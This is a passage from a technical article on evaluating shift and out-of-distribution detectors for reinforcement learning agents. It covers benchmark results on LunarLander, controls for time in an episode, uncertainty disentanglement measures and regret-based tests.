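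The test in the familiar noisy hall must run long enough to measure a low alarm rate. If the detector stays silent for 300 independent steps there, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. It is better to test several noise levels than two. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) repeats its basic experiments with normally distributed reward noise whose standard deviation takes five values from 0.1 to 10, and a tester could use the same range. Those experiments measure how well agents learn and do not combine the noise with unfamiliar states.

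The table compares three simple detectors in an invented example. The reward's standard deviation, σ, is 1 in quiet states and 5 in noisy ones. The value estimate is correct in familiar states and 5 too low in unfamiliar ones. The first detector fires when the size of the error exceeds 3. The second fires when the size of the error divided by σ exceeds 3, and it uses the correct σ, which is a generous assumption in unfamiliar states. The third fires on 1% of familiar steps and 90% of unfamiliar ones.

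| Condition | Should it fire? | Raw TD error | Standardised error | Unfamiliarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, quiet | No | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Familiar, noisy | No | **55%** | 0.3% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar, quiet | Yes | 98% | 98% | 90% |
| Unfamiliar, noisy | Yes | 71% | 2% | 90% |
| Familiar, quiet, mean reward drops by 5 | Yes | 98% | 98% | 1% |
| Familiar, noisy, mean reward drops by 5 | Yes | 71% | 2% | 1% |
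| Familiar, quiet reward becomes noisy | If the designer counts it as a shift | 55% | 55% | 1% |

Suppose a tester runs only the first four conditions and pools the results, with noise in 5% of the familiar steps and 5% of the unfamiliar ones. The raw TD error then catches 96% of the unfamiliar steps and fires on 3% of the familiar ones. Its AUROC is a high 0.98, even though it fires on more than half of the steps in the familiar noisy hall. If half of the steps were noisy, its AUROC would be 0.81. A pooled score therefore depends on how much noise the tester includes, and only separate results for each condition show that the detector mistakes familiar noise for shift.

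The second and last rows have identical errors, although the noise is new in only one of them, so no threshold on the raw error can separate them. The standardised error can, because it compares each error with the noise the agent learned to expect. It rarely catches a drop in the mean within one step in a noisy state, so the tester should report alarms per episode as well as per step. For detectors that check transitions, a complete test would also include a change in the dynamics, such as a slower motor.

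### The OOD-RL-Bench results

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, compares eight detectors on nine disturbances. Its agent is a version of DQN trained to land the craft in LunarLander, where the state is eight numbers: position, velocity, tilt, rotation speed and whether each leg touches the ground. The researchers fitted every detector to the same 30 normal episodes of up to 500 steps. They ran 20 episodes with each disturbance, which always began at step 166.

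Five of the nine disturbances alter the recorded observations after the flight. The other four act during the flight, so the agent responds to them and may end up somewhere new. The table gives the best detector for each disturbance. The false-positive rate is the share of normal steps the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of disturbed steps.

| Disturbance | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Average delay in steps |
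|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the observations | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Sudden jump in the observations | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45.3 |
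| Larger state changes | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297.3 |
| Larger state changes after one action only | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334.0 |
| State changes that grow gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326.1 |

The first four disturbances are nearly solved, but a detector with a respectable AUROC can still be a poor alarm. To catch 95% of the steps with a stuck actuator, it would have to flag half of the normal steps as well. Detection also depends heavily on the size of the disturbance. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when each change of state was 15% larger than normal, and 0.927 when the changes were 2.2 times as large.

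The stuck actuator shows that a high score does not identify the cause. Kernel density did best because the fault put the craft into unusual states, and it would have responded the same way to anything else that did.

The next table averages over all nine disturbances. The time-series detector computes statistics such as the mean, slope and autocorrelation over a short window. The autoencoder's score is its reconstruction error. The last column, explained below, comes from episodes without disturbances.

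| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean false-positive rate | Mean delay in steps | AUROC with no disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | **0.874** | 38% | 271.9 | 0.675 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | **49.2** | 0.642 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163.1 | 0.376 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 131.6 | 0.669 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130.3 | 0.457 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 108.9 | 0.661 |
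| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 261.6 | 0.812 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 145.5 | 0.637 |

PEDM, which scores each step by the closest of many predicted next states, was on average the best at ranking disturbed steps above normal ones. But it was the slowest to raise an alarm, because many disturbed steps scored higher than normal ones without reaching its strict threshold. An episode without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the time left after the disturbance begins. The 334.0 in the first table therefore means PEDM raised no alarm in any of those 20 episodes.

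The delays aren't fairly comparable because the detectors' thresholds give them different false-alarm rates. An alarm that fired at random on 1% of steps would have an average delay of about 96 steps, shorter than that of every detector except time-series features. CUSUM responded fastest to larger state changes after a single action, at 145.9 steps, but its AUROC there was 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so some of its early alarms were probably luck. A fairer comparison would first set every threshold to produce the same number of false alarms per normal episode.

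The averages also depend on the choice of disturbances. Much of the 0.839 average for time-series features comes from three observation faults that they detect almost perfectly. The features scored only 0.533 on delayed observations. All the results come from one agent in one game, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the framework, not as a ranking to rely on.

### Controlling for time

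The Lyapunov detector measures how quickly similar situations drift apart. It finds a moment in the normal recordings that resembles the current one, follows both forward for several steps and averages the logarithm of the growth in the distance between them. Mittag and colleagues found that it distinguished the steps after the disturbance began from the steps before it with an AUROC of 0.901.

A lander descends early in an episode and settles on the ground later, so a detector's score can change even without a disturbance. Suppose the score averages 0.2 before step 166 and 0.5 afterwards, in both normal and disturbed episodes. Comparing late steps with early ones in the disturbed episodes would wrongly suggest that the detector responds to the disturbance, when its score only changes with time in the episode.

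Mittag and colleagues tested whether detectors respond to elapsed time alone by labelling everything after step 166 as abnormal in episodes where nothing was wrong. The Lyapunov detector still reached an AUROC of 0.812, the highest of the eight detectors. Kernel density scored 0.376, which is below the chance level of 0.5, so it tended to rate later steps as less abnormal than earlier ones.

In their main results, they therefore compare each disturbed step with the same timestep of a normal episode started from the same random seed. This lowered the Lyapunov detector's mean AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance, but PEDM's only from 0.935 to 0.874.

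They also offer a simpler correction, which subtracts the AUROC without a disturbance from the raw AUROC and adds 0.5. It gives 0.59 for the Lyapunov detector and 0.76 for PEDM when applied to the averages. The correction lowers good detectors' scores too much, because a raw AUROC cannot exceed 1. A detector with PEDM's AUROC of 0.675 on normal episodes could never score above 0.825, even if it separated every disturbed step from every normal one.

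Two episodes matched by time can still differ. After a live fault, one craft may still be in the air when the other has landed, and a detector may respond to that difference instead of the fault. The four-condition test also needs to control for time, because if the robot always reached the noisy hall late in its shift, a score that rises with time would look sensitive to noise.

### The missing reward tests

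None of the nine disturbances changes the reward, and the published tests use a deterministic version of LunarLander, so all of the normal steps are in the familiar quiet condition. The benchmark therefore cannot show which detectors would mistake reward noise for a shift.

The gap would be easy to fill. Each recorded step already includes the reward, and researchers can add new disturbances and detectors without changing the software's core. Adding noise to the recorded rewards is realistic for an agent that has stopped learning, because it would have acted the same way whatever rewards it received. Training an agent on noisy rewards would provide the condition in which noise is familiar. The benchmark would then need detectors that use the reward, since a detector that ignores it would raise no alarm in that condition even if it couldn't tell noise from shift.

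Charpentier and colleagues disturbed states, actions and transitions, but not rewards, on the grounds that these "would not affect the model at testing time". This is correct for their purposes, because a trained network computes its uncertainty from the state without using the reward. TD errors do depend on the reward, so we can't use their results to judge a monitor based on TD errors.

An earlier benchmark has the same gap. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed gravity, masses, lengths and forces in CartPole and Pendulum, and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They kept only the versions in which the trained agent failed, so the test covers only harmful shifts. The detectors were ensembles, dropout and DropConnect, which switches off random connections in a network instead of whole units.

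In their best trials, ensembles reached an AUROC of 0.993 on CartPole, 0.910 on Pong and 0.619 on Pendulum. The 0.993 came from a test in which the CartPole pole was four times its normal length. The other four trials of that test scored between 0.826 and 0.870, and the average of all five was 0.883. DropConnect averaged 0.880 on the same test, so the two methods were practically tied. Under eight times normal gravity, DropConnect's best trial reached 0.992, but its average was 0.824. A designer who trains one detector should expect a score near the average.

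More severe corruption was sometimes harder to detect. As the blur in Pong increased over three levels, the ensemble's best AUROC fell from 0.910 to 0.841.

### Varying noise and data separately

No reinforcement learning benchmark appears to run all four conditions. The closest experiment is in image and data classification. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) varied noise and lack of data one at a time. It added noise by swapping the labels of a growing share of the training examples, from none to all, and created a lack of data by training on as little as 1% of the examples. An aleatoric estimate should rise in the first experiment and stay level in the second, and an epistemic estimate should do the reverse.

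They stress that testing only for the rises is not enough. A model that reported its total uncertainty under both names would pass, because the total rises in both experiments. Their measure, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error, therefore also penalises each estimate for responding to the wrong cause:

UDE = ¼ ( |ρ(uₐ, Uₐ) − 1| + |ρ(uₑ, Uₑ) − 1| + |ρ(uₐ, Uₑ)| + |ρ(uₑ, Uₐ)| )

Here uₐ and uₑ are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and ρ is the correlation. Uₐ is the accuracy lost to swapped labels, and Uₑ is the accuracy lost to missing data. A perfect pair of estimates scores 0.

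The paper's best result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was a UDE of 0.248, from an ensemble trained from scratch. The table shows the size of each correlation.

| Estimate | With added label noise | With less training data |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.999 | **0.947** |
| Epistemic | 0.015 | 0.974 |

The epistemic estimate rose as data became scarcer and hardly responded to noise, which is what a detector of unfamiliar states needs. The aleatoric estimate responded to both noise and the amount of data. On a smaller image collection, CIFAR-10, it generally fell as the training set shrank. If σ did the same, it would be too small in rarely visited states, and the standardised error would raise false alarms there.

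When the networks instead predicted a mean and a variance for each class score, the epistemic estimates also rose with label noise. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble whose members all started from the same pretrained network had a UDE of 0.545, worse than the 0.332 of an ensemble trained from scratch. Many robots use pretrained vision networks, so a designer should test the detector in the form the robot will use.

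A correlation measures how consistently an estimate follows accuracy, not how much the estimate changes. If accuracy fell from 90% to 80% to 70% while an estimate rose from 1.00 to 1.01 to 1.02, the correlation would be a perfect −1, though the estimate had barely changed. For an alarm, the size of the change matters more. De Jong and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured averages over whole datasets, so their results do not guarantee that the estimates work for individual examples.

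The researchers never combined swapped labels with a small training set, so the experiment has no counterpart to the unfamiliar noisy condition. Using a small training set also differs from testing on unfamiliar inputs, because the test images still came from the same source as the training images.

### When the two estimates rise and fall together

A widely cited result suggests that current methods hardly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a rank correlation of at least 0.78 between the estimates of the two. Rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

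In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested image classifiers. Twelve of their methods produce a distribution of possible predictions, as an ensemble does, and a standard formula splits the uncertainty in that distribution into two parts. The correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

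With correlations this high, the two estimates rank the images in much the same order, so the second adds little information to the first. If a designer sent images with high epistemic uncertainty to a person and asked for a new photograph when aleatoric uncertainty was high, many images would qualify for both.

The correlation does not prove that the estimates are wrong, because the true quantities may rise and fall together. If a warehouse robot visits noisier aisles less often, perfect estimates of noise and missing data would rank the aisles in the same order, with a correlation of 1.

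How much of the observed correlation is real in this sense is disputed. Mucsányi and colleagues found that ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, so some correlation is unavoidable. They estimated it at no more than 0.45 by comparing human labellers' disagreement with the models' epistemic estimates. But errors in those estimates would weaken the correlation, so 0.45 may be too low. Paplhám and colleagues instead measured both quantities directly, using images that each had many human labels. The true correlation was 0.87 on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels per image, and at most 0.62 on a group of eight specialised datasets. A correlation of 0.78 could therefore be accurate on one dataset but a sign of failure on another.

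The result from de Jong and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On ImageNet, an epistemic estimate can stay almost constant when noise is added, even though the aleatoric estimate changes when data is missing. The overall correlation can't show which estimate is responding to the wrong change.

Each estimate also has to work on its own task, since two random number generators would have a low correlation too. Mucsányi and colleagues found a promising pair in Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, which had a correlation of only 0.15. Mahalanobis distance was the best at detecting corrupted images and was unrelated to human disagreement. However, their Mahalanobis detector had trained on corruptions of the same strength as those in the test, and it lost its advantage on stronger ones. The result is still a reason to build separate scores for noise and unfamiliarity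 rather than split one model's uncertainty in two.

The four-hall test avoids most of this dispute because it makes noise and familiarity unrelated by design, so a correlation between a noise estimate and an unfamiliarity score means one of them is faulty. The exception is ensemble disagreement, where some correlation with noise is expected, because even a correct ensemble disagrees more in the noisy hall after equal numbers of visits.

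### Testing against regret

Paplhám and colleagues propose replacing tests on unfamiliar inputs with a test of regret, the part of a model's expected error that the best possible predictor would avoid. For squared errors, regret is the second term of the decomposition at the start. It is therefore 0 in case A, where the reward is noisy, and 25 in case B, where the estimate is wrong.

The test ranks all cases by the epistemic score, sets aside those with the highest scores and measures the average regret of the rest. It repeats this for every possible share of cases set aside. With equal numbers of cases A and B, a perfect score would rank every B above every A, so the average regret would be zero once half of the cases were set aside. With a random score, the regret would average 12.5.

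A test on unfamiliar inputs measures how well a detector recognizes unfamiliarity, not how well it detects regret. The best possible detector for this test is the density ratio p_new(x)/p_train(x), which depends only on how common an input is in each setting. A robot in a new hall may have correct estimates by luck, in which case the regret is zero even though the hall is unfamiliar. If the reward in a familiar state drops from 10 to 5, the regret is 25 even though the state looks the same.

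The choice of test changes which method ranks first. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H by both tests, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled the training images and 0.04 when they did not. Chance alone does not explain the disagreement, because two runs of the regret test had a correlation of 0.93. The two tests agreed more on a dataset for estimating age from faces, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47.

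They also measure how well a method's two estimates work together. All errors matter in some applications and only avoidable ones in others, so a good pair of estimates should work for both when combined with suitable weights. The Pareto gap is the distance from the best achievable trade-offs, where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. On the two datasets where separate estimates could have helped most, the best combination's gap was only 4% and 9% smaller than that of the better estimate alone.

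Tests on unfamiliar inputs are still the right ones for a designer who wants to know whether a robot has left its training area. Regret is the better test if the alarm is supposed to mean that the robot's estimates are wrong. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that no measure of uncertainty is best for every purpose. They found that the standard epistemic measure was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while another was better for choosing which examples to label.

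Measuring regret requires the true average outcome, which is why Paplhám and colleagues needed images with many human labels. In a simulator, the tester can repeat the same action from the same state hundreds of times and average the results. The average should cover complete episodes, not single steps, because in case C the regret for the one-step target is only 0.16 although the estimate is off by 40.
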